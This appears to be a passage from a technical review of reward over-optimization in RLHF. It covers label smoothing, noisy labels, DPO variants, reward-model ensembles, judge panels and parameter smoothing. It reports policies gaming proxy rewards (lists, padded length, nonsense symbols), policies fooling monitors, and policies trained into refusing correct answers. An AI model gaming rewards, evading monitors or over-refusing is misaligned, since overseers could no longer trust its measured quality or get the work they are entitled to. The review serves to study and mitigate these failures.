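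Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how reliable a reward model is in such territory. They first trained a model to predict the text in the preference data. They then counted a response as unfamiliar if it contained any token to which that model gave almost no probability. During PPO training, they compared the policy's responses with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy agreed with the gold model about which was better. Over three runs, the agreement was:

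| Run | Familiar responses | Unfamiliar responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

Agreement by chance would be 50%. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training, so the policy increasingly relied on the proxy's least reliable scores. Smoothing would not fix this, because making a model less confident about its training pairs gives it no information about which of two unfamiliar responses is better.

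Dai and colleagues instead gave low values to tokens that the preference data did not support. Gold reward then kept rising along with proxy reward, while most of the methods they compared it with, including a KL penalty, still overoptimized.

Smoothing also weakens systematic preferences without removing them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy kept exploiting this until training collapsed.

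### What flipped labels do to gold reward

Preference data is already noisy before anyone adds noise deliberately. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies estimating that 20 to 40 per cent of preferences are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63 per cent of the time. If every pair has one right answer and both annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, these figures imply error rates of about 16 and 25 per cent, somewhat lower than the range *ROPO* cites. Some disagreement also reflects real differences in taste rather than mistakes.

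Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, found that flipping preference labels generally made overoptimization worse, rather than delaying it as a regularizer would. They trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then repeated the experiment with 25 per cent of the labels flipped. They optimized against each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, using up to 405 samples per prompt. With both methods, most gold scores showed more severe overoptimization when the labels were flipped.

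Their own method performed better. It trains the reward model to keep generating text while it learns to score responses, which preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. Even with the flipped labels, its gold score peaked above 1.0 and declined little afterwards.

Dai and colleagues ran a similar test with 15 per cent label noise and a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy. The noise lowered gold reward for every method they tried, including their own. Khalaf and colleagues also found that reversing a quarter of the labels made hacking more pronounced in their best-of-n experiments. All these flips were synthetic, and Yang and colleagues caution that such flips may not represent real annotation errors.

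The results show why fixed flips are a poor substitute for smoothing. When many comparisons address the same question, both reduce the gap the model learns. Smoothing at 10 per cent on top of 25 per cent flips gives a combined flip rate of 30 per cent, which lowers the cap on that gap from 2.2 to about 0.85. When the data contain no similar comparisons, smoothing weakens a comparison's influence, whereas flipping its label reverses that influence without weakening it.

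Theory suggests that ordinary accuracy tests could miss much of the damage. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. If good and bad examples are well separated in the model's internal representation, the error rate on new pairs stays near zero even at flip rates approaching one half, given enough data. For less separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as

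$$\frac{1}{(1-2n)^2}$$

where $n$ is the flip rate. Flipping 25 per cent of labels therefore requires about four times as much data, and flipping 40 per cent about 25 times as much. The factor $1-2n$ is again Youden's index for symmetric flips.

Im and Li saw the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognize two kinds of behaviour. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the behaviour whose examples were better separated. But the theory and these tests both use new pairs from the same distribution as the training data. A reward model could be accurate on those pairs and still give the wrong scores to an optimized policy's outputs. Im and Li leave online reinforcement learning as an open question.

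### Choosing which labels to soften

Smoothing every label equally also weakens the correct ones, so it may help to find the suspicious labels first. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, did this by training ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, averaged the result across the ten models, and called this average the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher.

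GPT-4's judgements on a separate validation set support this measure. They matched the original labels on 95.6 per cent of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4 per cent of pairs with a strength near zero and only 16.4 per cent of the 500 weakest. Reward models trained only on the weakest fifth of the training data did worse than chance, but flipping those labels made the pairs useful for training.

Smoothing helped most clearly on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where soft labels improved validation accuracy considerably. With hard labels, training loss on this data fell quickly to zero while validation loss rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was learning superficial patterns. In one of their example pairs, the prompt asks for a singer's home address, and the chosen response refuses while the rejected one complies. The average gap on this pair was 9.16, which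 implies near certainty about the label. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss would have been lowest at a gap of 2.2.

They also tested the reward models in PPO without a KL penalty. One model used a *margin*, which requires a larger reward gap on pairs with stronger preferences. Another used the margin and also smoothed the labels of pairs with negative preference strength. With the margin alone, the policy's distance from the reference model rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, but it grew steadily when they added smoothing.

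GPT-4 also judged the final policies to be better, with much larger gains on harmful prompts than on requests for help. Steady training and a better final policy are encouraging, but they do not show how true reward changed along the way. The method also cannot detect an error that all ten models share. If annotators consistently favoured long answers, the models would probably all learn to favour them too, and the biased labels would look like strong, reliable preferences.

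Uniform smoothing has had less consistent results. Yang and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. With 40,000 training pairs, smoothing raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 68.2 to 72.1 per cent but lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's from 64.5 to 61.1 per cent. The larger model's gain came mainly from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 57.9 to 79.7 per cent. Its safety accuracy fell from 74.7 to 67.5 per cent, so a policy trained against it might exploit it more easily on safety.

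### Training the policy directly on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score gap with

$$z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. With hard labels, the loss on a pair that occurs once keeps falling as $z$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. A policy that fully minimized it would never produce the rejected response, and the KL penalty would have no effect.

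*Conservative DPO* applies label smoothing to this loss, so $z$ has the same cap of 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. This cap is loose, because at $\beta = 0.1$ it still lets the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a correction for data in which a known share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. With $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ for the ordinary loss, *robust DPO* minimizes

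$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO adds the $\varepsilon$ term, while robust DPO subtracts it. Averaged over random label flips, the robust DPO loss equals the loss with clean labels, because the contributions of $\ell(-z)$ from flipped and unflipped labels cancel.

The two changes have opposite effects on a single pair. Ordinary DPO pushes $z$ upward with strength $\sigma(-z)$. Conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this, and robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the push is:

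| | $z = 0$ | $z = 2.2$ | $z = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Robust DPO | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Robust DPO therefore recovers the right preference when many comparisons bear on the same question, but on an isolated pair it weights the label even more heavily than ordinary DPO does. Chowdhury and colleagues report that it withstood added label noise better than ordinary and conservative DPO on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Those tests measure recovery from random errors already in the data, so they give no reason to add more. In the same paper's theory, such errors raise the bound on the policy's shortfall by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.67 at a flip rate of 20 per cent.

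### Dynamic labels

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two ways sparse comparisons can mislead such methods. The policy may adopt a poor response that looks good by chance, or get worse by moving away from a good response that looks bad by chance. For both problems, they construct cases with three responses in which DPO and several related methods have at least a 10 per cent chance of losing a fixed amount of true reward, however large the data set.

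Their *dynamic labels* deal with the second problem. For each pair, they work out the label at which the gradient would vanish, then move the current label a little toward it at every step. If the first response won a share $p$ of the comparisons and the current gap is $d$, that label is

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\sigma(d) - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If a pair was compared once and the first response won, $p = 1$ and $\bar{y}$ is the model's own prediction, as in iterative data smoothing. If a pair has mixed results, $\bar{y}$ reaches 1 when the model's prediction matches $p$. The label can then stay at 1, so the learned preference doesn't have to fade.

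Rashidinejad and Tian analyse the gap and the label as a pair of differential equations. Dividing one by the other shows how far the gap can move in total:

$$d_{\mathrm{end}} - d_{\mathrm{start}} = \frac{a\,f\,(2p-1)}{\gamma}\,(1 - y_{\mathrm{end}})$$

Here $f$ is the pair's share of all comparisons, $a$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ is the speed at which labels move. With $a/\gamma = 100$ and a learned gap that starts at zero, a pair that makes up a thousandth of the data and always had the same winner moves the gap by only about 0.05. For a pair that makes up half the data and has a true gap of 1, the learned gap reaches about 0.91. A wrong label on the first pair would also move its gap by only about 0.05.

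Rashidinejad and Tian combined dynamic labels with POWER, their method for the first problem, which optimizes the policy against a pessimistic estimate of the reward. They trained Llama-3-8B models either on existing preference pairs or on new pairs that they sampled from the starting model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo in per cent, first on AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and then on Arena-Hard:

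| Training pairs | DPO | Conservative DPO | POWER | POWER with dynamic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing | 18.5 / 10.0 | 19.1 / 8.5 | 29.6 / 19.0 | 31.5 / 21.5 |
| HelpSteer2, sampled | 40.9 / 29.6 | 42.3 / 34.4 | 43.5 / 31.5 | 47.2 / 34.8 |
| UltraFeedback, existing | 22.5 / 13.3 | 21.1 / 11.4 | 23.7 / 16.0 | 27.0 / 17.3 |
| UltraFeedback, sampled | 44.2 / 38.4 | 45.0 / 39.5 | 46.9 / 38.0 | 49.0 / 41.5 |

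Constant smoothing scored higher than DPO in all four comparisons where the preference pairs came from the starting model, but lower in three of the four where they came from elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that smoothing works best close to the training data, because the starting models and the source of the labels also differed between the two kinds of run.

Dynamic labels improved every score, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The scores are final win rates from an automated judge, so the gains could reflect better learning in general rather than less exploitation.

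### Testing smoothing against gold reward

*CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of reward models for music, applied label smoothing while pretraining on machine-made labels. After fine-tuning, accuracy on real data was 77.8 per cent for musical quality and 74.0 per cent for following instructions, compared with 75.2 and 71.0 per cent without smoothing. Accuracy also depended less on when training stopped. No policy was trained against these models in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether smoothing made them harder to exploit.

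*RRPO* (2025) uses smoothing to prevent reward hacking in reinforcement learning for emotional speech, but combines it with two other regularizers. The lie-detector study used a smoothed reward model in reinforcement learning as a routine setting. No published experiment seems to have varied only the smoothing rate and tracked gold reward during language model training.

Such an experiment would need to account for the fact that smoothing shrinks the scores. If it cuts them by 31 per cent, as it does for pairs with 90 per cent agreement at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an unchanged KL coefficient acts as if it were about 45 per cent larger. Gold reward might then hold up longer simply because the policy moves less. Comparing gold reward at equal KL distance from the starting policy could rule this out. If smoothing makes the reward model harder to exploit, gold reward should reach a higher peak when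 plotted against KL distance.

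## Does averaging several reward models remove exploitable errors?

Averaging several reward models shrinks the errors unique to each model but not the errors they share. In experiments, averaging often raised the true reward a policy could reach and reduced overoptimization, but policies still exploited mistakes common to all the models. Shared mistakes are frequent, even among language-model judges from different companies.

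### What an average leaves behind

Suppose $k$ reward models score the same response. Each model's error has variance $v$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $c$. The average of the $k$ errors then has variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\big[kv + k(k-1)cv\big] = \frac{v\,(1+(k-1)c)}{k}$$

In the brackets, $kv$ comes from the individual errors and $k(k-1)cv$ from the pairs of models. As $k$ grows, the result approaches $cv$, not zero.

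With $v = 1$, averaging five models with independent errors reduces the variance from 1 to 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. In effect, each error has a shared part with variance $cv$ and a private part with variance $(1-c)v$, and averaging reduces only the private part.

Averaging can still help a lot. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where true values and normal errors both have variance 1, a single reward model picks a response with an expected true value of 1.25. Averaging five models raises this to 1.40 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.61 if their errors are independent. Adding random noise lowered the expected true value.

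Averaging reduces the reward for an exploit that works on only one model. Suppose one of the five models overrates responses with a certain phrase by 2 points, and using the phrase lowers true quality by 0.5. The phrase then raises the flawed model's score by 1.5 points but lowers the average by 0.1, because the error adds only 0.4 to the average. If all five models overrate the phrase by 2 points, the average rises by 1.5 points too. And if only one model overrates the phrase but using it doesn't lower quality, the average still rewards it, though less than the flawed model does.

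A low measured correlation does not rule out shared exploits. If all five models overrate a style that is rare in the test responses, that style hardly affects the correlation, but reinforcement learning can make it common.

### Scoring with a random member

To save computation, a trainer could draw one member of the ensemble at random to score each response. If the members' scores are $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with average $\bar r$, the expected score is $\bar r$. Without group normalization, the expected policy gradient is therefore the same as with averaging. The random draw adds noise with variance

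$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

which averages $v(1-c)(k-1)/k$ over responses. With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.4. Together with the 0.6 left in the average, it gives 1, the error variance of a single model. But the 0.4 is fresh noise that averages out over training, while the 0.6 recurs and the policy can learn to exploit it. Random choice therefore protects against exploits as well as averaging does, but no better, and it makes updates noisier. The same holds for rotating verifiers to make an exploit unreliable.

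The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if a reward model adds a constant to its scores for all responses to a prompt, so this constant can differ between models. If the trainer draws a new ensemble member to score each response, these differences add noise to the rewards. Using one member for the whole group of responses to a prompt avoids this, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so members with very different scales get equal influence.

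### Averaging and pessimism

An ensemble also shows where its members disagree, which an average ignores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the average with two pessimistic rules. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score in the ensemble. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* subtracts a multiple of the variance among the members:

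$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives pessimism from reward models that give a distribution of possible scores instead of one number. One of its approaches lets an imaginary adversary make the distribution worse, at a price that rises with the KL divergence from the original. For an ensemble with equally weighted members, this idea gives the score

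$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}e^{-r_i/\tau}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ is the adversary's price. When $\tau$ is very large, this is the average, and when $\tau$ is very small, it is the minimum. When the members disagree only slightly, it is close to the uncertainty-weighted rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$.

The rules differ most when exploits are private. Suppose each of five models overrates a different phrase by 2 points, and a response can contain any number of these phrases. The unearned reward is:

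| Phrases in the response | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averaging the reward models' scores rewards each phrase separately, so training can pick the phrases up one at a time. Taking the minimum adds no reward until all five are present, so a policy is unlikely to find the combination. Subtracting half the variance from the average makes the first phrase nearly worthless but still rewards each additional one. A response with all five phrases is wrongly rewarded under all three rules, because the reward models then agree on the wrong score.

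Pessimism can also hold back real improvements. If a new and better kind of response deserves 1 point and the five models give it 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, the average is right but the minimum is only 0.2. Pessimistic rules help only if disagreement among the models is a good sign of error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites 2022 work by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. They partly blamed the similarity of the members, which all came from one language model.

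### Five copies of one reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. They followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences as the gold standard. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds, which determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. In a second set of experiments, 25 per cent of the preference labels were wrong.

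The first tests used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters. The ensembles' final gold reward was higher than the average single model's by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy labels. The pessimistic rules showed no overoptimization in either case, but averaging the models' rewards still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

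These percentages compare results at the largest number of samples, where performance with a single reward model may be well past its peak. Using fewer samples with the single model could narrow the gap. The ensemble's members all trained on the same wrong labels, so averaging could not simply cancel those errors. It probably helped because the members generalized differently from them.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, which lowered performance. The ensembles therefore did more than keep the policy close to its starting point.

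The likely reason is that training on the average moved the policy towards responses that some members overrated. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the average, but only by about 20 per cent under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Four members did about as well as five, and clearly better than three, so a small ensemble gave most of the benefit.

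### Different pretraining, same exploits

All five members in those experiments started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether more varied members would do better. They pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which affected the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of task and size.

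The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs but often disagreed about which response was best. To measure how much of the apparent gain was specific to one model, Eisenstein and colleagues used one model to choose the best of 64 summaries and others to score its choices. With 3-billion-parameter models, the chosen summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a random summary under the model that chose them. The gain was 1.96 points, or 11 per cent smaller, under models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 points, or 24 per cent smaller, under models that also differed in pretraining seed.

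Ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave better results than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. A larger reward model judged the best-of-64 summaries against those of the original policy. The win rate was 85.3 per cent with a single 3-billion-parameter model, 87.3 per cent with an average over fine-tuning seeds and 90.0 per cent with an average over pretraining seeds.

Their reinforcement-learning results show how the ensembles affected overoptimization. This table gives the larger model's scores for a dialogue policy trained against the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters:

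| KL coefficient | Single model | Average over fine-tuning seeds | Average over pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a single reward model, loosening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered the score. With the average of reward models from different pretraining seeds, the score kept improving and reached a higher peak, as it should with a successful defense against overoptimization. But loosening the penalty further lowered that score too.

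The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen this data, to judge the policies trained against the 3-billion-parameter reward models. This evaluation showed more reward hacking, although ensembles still did better than single reward models.

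Pessimism helped less here than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. With the largest reward models, taking the minimum over pretraining seeds gave a win rate of 88.3 per cent, below the 90.0 per cent for the average. With the smallest, the minimum was slightly better, at 72.7 per cent against 72.1 per cent. There was less error for pessimism to correct because the preference labels came from people, with no added flips, and using 64 samples put much less optimization pressure on the reward model than using 12,500.

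None of the ensembles prevented exploits that worked on every member. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, the policy used lists in about half of its responses. For Reddit posts, training against the ensemble led the policy to write summaries twice as long and copy longer passages. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong.

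Some of these habits exaggerated real patterns in the data. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policy wrote summaries far longer than the ones the annotators had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but not far from their training data, where the members can all overextend the same pattern. Their agreement makes the score look reliable, so pessimism does not help.

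### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models takes about five times as much computation per score as a single model. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into one network. The models must start from the same pretrained model, because averaging the parameters of unrelated networks usually produces a network that does not work. WARM therefore cannot use the more varied ensembles that did best in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

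If scores depended linearly on the parameters, averaging parameters and averaging scores would give the same result. In a neural network they differ. Suppose a feature of the response adds $ab$ points to the score, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters in successive layers. A training run that learns the feature ends with $a = b = 1$, and one that does not ends with $a = b = 0$. If a share $p$ of the runs learn the feature, then

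$$\text{average of the scores} = p, \qquad \text{score from averaged parameters} = p \times p = p^2$$

A feature that only one run in five learned counts for 0.2 points when the trainer averages scores, but only 0.04 when the trainer averages parameters. Ramé and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why WARM favors what the runs have in common. This weakens both exploits and useful features that only some runs learned. An exploit that every run learned keeps its full value.

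Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, also merge parameters, but their components start out as copies inside a single network. Their method works as follows:

1. It copies certain layers of a fine-tuned language model eight times. Each copy is called an *expert*.
2. One expert processes every token. A router also sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven.
3. The whole model trains on preference pairs.
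4. The method merges the experts into one ordinary reward model, with a weight of 0.75 on the expert that was always active. It learns the other weights from 1,000 preference pairs.

Policies were trained with PPO against a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, and a 13-billion-parameter model served as the gold standard. With a single ordinary reward model, gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged models, it peaked higher and then declined, but ended well above the level reached after the single model's collapse. Merged models trained with four or six routed experts generally produced higher gold reward than WARM and than four-member ensembles using the average or either pessimistic rule. The merged model was as fast as a single one, while the four-member ensemble took about four times as long.

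The differences were smaller when a separate language model judged the responses. The six-expert version beat the average ensemble in 22.0 per cent of comparisons, lost in 17.6 per cent and tied in the rest. The four-expert version won 11.8 per cent and lost 17.1 per cent. The single-model baseline was also weak, choosing the preferred response in 44.6 per cent of helpfulness pairs, worse than guessing.

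Merging may not be what protected the policy. Without merging, the six-expert model reached a lower peak in gold reward, but its gold reward generally kept rising throughout training, while the merged version's rose higher and then declined. The gold model was also trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it could have missed errors that came from the data.

### Changing the features that the models share

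If all the members prefer longer responses, the remedy has to change what they learn. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* does this by restricting how a reward model builds its score:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{j}\theta_j(x,y)\,\Phi_j, \qquad \theta_j,\ \Phi_j \ge 0$$

Here $\theta_j$ measures how strongly feature $j$ is present in a response, and $\Phi_j$ is the weight of that feature across all responses. The method learns a probability distribution for each. Its priors favor values near zero, so the model has to explain the preferences with few features. A feature that often predicts the wrong preference can end up with almost no weight.

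With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 40,000 training pairs, the accuracy on four sets of preference pairs was, in per cent:

| | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 64.5 |
| Ensemble | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 65.2 |
| Bayesian model | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

The advantage was smaller with a newer Gemma model. On RewardBench, for example, the single model scored 75.7 per cent, the ensemble 77.8 and the Bayesian model 79.7.

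A test set in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted is more relevant to exploitation. The correlation between a response's length and its reward fell from 0.488 with the ordinary model to 0.123 with the Bayesian one. The method had no information about which feature was length, so it may also reduce biases that nobody has identified. In a best-of-n test, the ordinary model led to reward hacking as n increased, while the Bayesian model's scores stayed in line with gold reward.

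The evidence from reinforcement learning is less direct. Two human experts preferred a policy trained with the Bayesian reward model to the original policy in 51 per cent of comparisons and preferred the original in 31 per cent. But this result does not show whether a policy trained with an ordinary reward model or an ensemble would have done as well.

### How many independent judges are there?

Developers increasingly use prompted language models as judges, and a panel of judges from different companies might seem to solve the problem of shared training. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The number of *effective votes* is the number of independent judges whose average error would have the same variance as the panel's. Setting $v/n$ equal to the variance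 formula for the average gives

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would amount to only about 2.6. Comparing pairs of responses from RewardBench is closer to what a reward model does, and on that task the nine judges amounted to 1.99 effective votes.

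All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The panel was no more accurate than its best member, except on one data set, where the difference was 0.2 percentage points. Using judges from different companies helped little, because the average correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

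Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes.

Newer judges are more accurate, but their remaining errors can be even more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each model judged 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs correctly, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

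Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent errors. The errors of frontier models and smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier judges' majority vote. For a reward, some loss of accuracy might be worthwhile if it leaves the policy fewer shared errors to exploit.

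Hossain and colleagues also show that the number of effective votes implied by the correlation between votes can be misleading. They changed some reference labels so that a group of judges with a known bias would fail together. As the share of changed labels rose to 20 per cent, the panel's majority became less reliable, but the number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An average correlation over the whole panel can hide a group of judges that fail on the same responses.

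### Judge panels inside reinforcement learning

Both studies measured errors on fixed sets of examples. Reinforcement learning can shift the policy's responses toward errors that the judges share, so a panel may provide less protection than its number of effective votes suggests. Wong and colleagues saw a similar effect when policies that learned to fool one monitor also fooled three others that were not used in training.

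Methods that account for correlation have not solved this. Kohli found that the more reliable ways of weighting the judges closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, report that methods for combining correlated judges had not been tested in reinforcement learning.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026) examines training with rewards from language-model judges. It finds that when the judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that using a jury of judges does not prevent this. The judges err by rejecting good answers rather than accepting bad ones. A panel can outvote one overcautious judge, but if every judge doubts the same kind of correct answer, the policy earns little reward for giving it.

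## Do smoother rewards and flatter optima reduce exploitation?

Averaging the reward over small changes to the policy's parameters, or penalizing sharp peaks, can reduce exploits that depend on fine detail. Limiting extreme scores weakens the incentive to keep pushing a score higher. In experiments, these methods have often raised true reward or delayed its fall. They offer little protection against an exploit that still works after small changes and scores moderately better than doing the task as intended.

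### Noise on the parameters

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Add to each parameter an independent normal disturbance with variance $s^2$, and write $\xi$ for all the disturbances together. When they are small, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[J(\theta+\xi)\big] \approx J(\theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2 J(\theta)$$

The last term adds up the curvature in every parameter direction. At a peak the curvature is negative, so the disturbances lower the average reward, and they lower it more at a sharper peak. Independent noise on the score doesn't change the average height of any peak, because $\mathbb{E}[J(\theta)+\epsilon] = J(\theta)$. Fresh label noise in supervised learning produces a similar curvature penalty, but only as a side effect of training.

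Suppose a policy has one parameter and its reward has two bell-shaped peaks, one for an exploit, with height 1.2 and width 0.1, and one for honest work, with height 1 and width 1. Averaging the reward over disturbances to the parameter with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the height of a peak of width $w$ by $w/\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$. With $s = 0.1$, the exploit's peak drops to 0.85 and the honest one only to 0.995, so honest work now scores higher. If the widths were swapped, the averaging would increase the exploit's lead.

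How sharp an exploit is probably depends on how much of the response has to be exactly right. Suppose an exploit needs one particular string of 200 tokens, and the policy gives each token a probability of 0.999. The policy then produces the string 82 per cent of the time. If parameter noise lowers each probability to 0.98, that falls to 2 per cent. An exploit that needs only one such token, such as a word that raises the judge's score, would still succeed 98 per cent of the time. Parameter noise should therefore work best against the "high complexity" hacks that resemble overfitting, but most hacks now seen in frontier models are simpler.

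### Searching with disturbed copies

Evolution strategies train a model with parameter noise alone. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion of them. Each step creates 30 copies of the model, adds different normal noise $\epsilon_i$ to each copy's parameters and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original model towards the copies that did well:

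$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $N$ the number of copies and $Z_i$ the reward of copy $i$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Apart from that normalization, the average step follows the gradient of the smoothed reward $\mathbb{E}[J(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)]$, where $\sigma$ is the noise scale. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) uses the same update rule.

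In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. They didn't check whether the model's own answer was correct, so a wrong answer of the right length could score well. Models trained using GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0 or 0.01 sometimes learned to write a few nonsense symbols. Models trained with evolution strategies never did, even without a KL penalty. At a mean reward of about 0.92, the evolution strategies models had a KL distance of 0.81 from the starting model. GRPO with a coefficient of 0.0167 produced a distance of 1.59 at a slightly lower reward.

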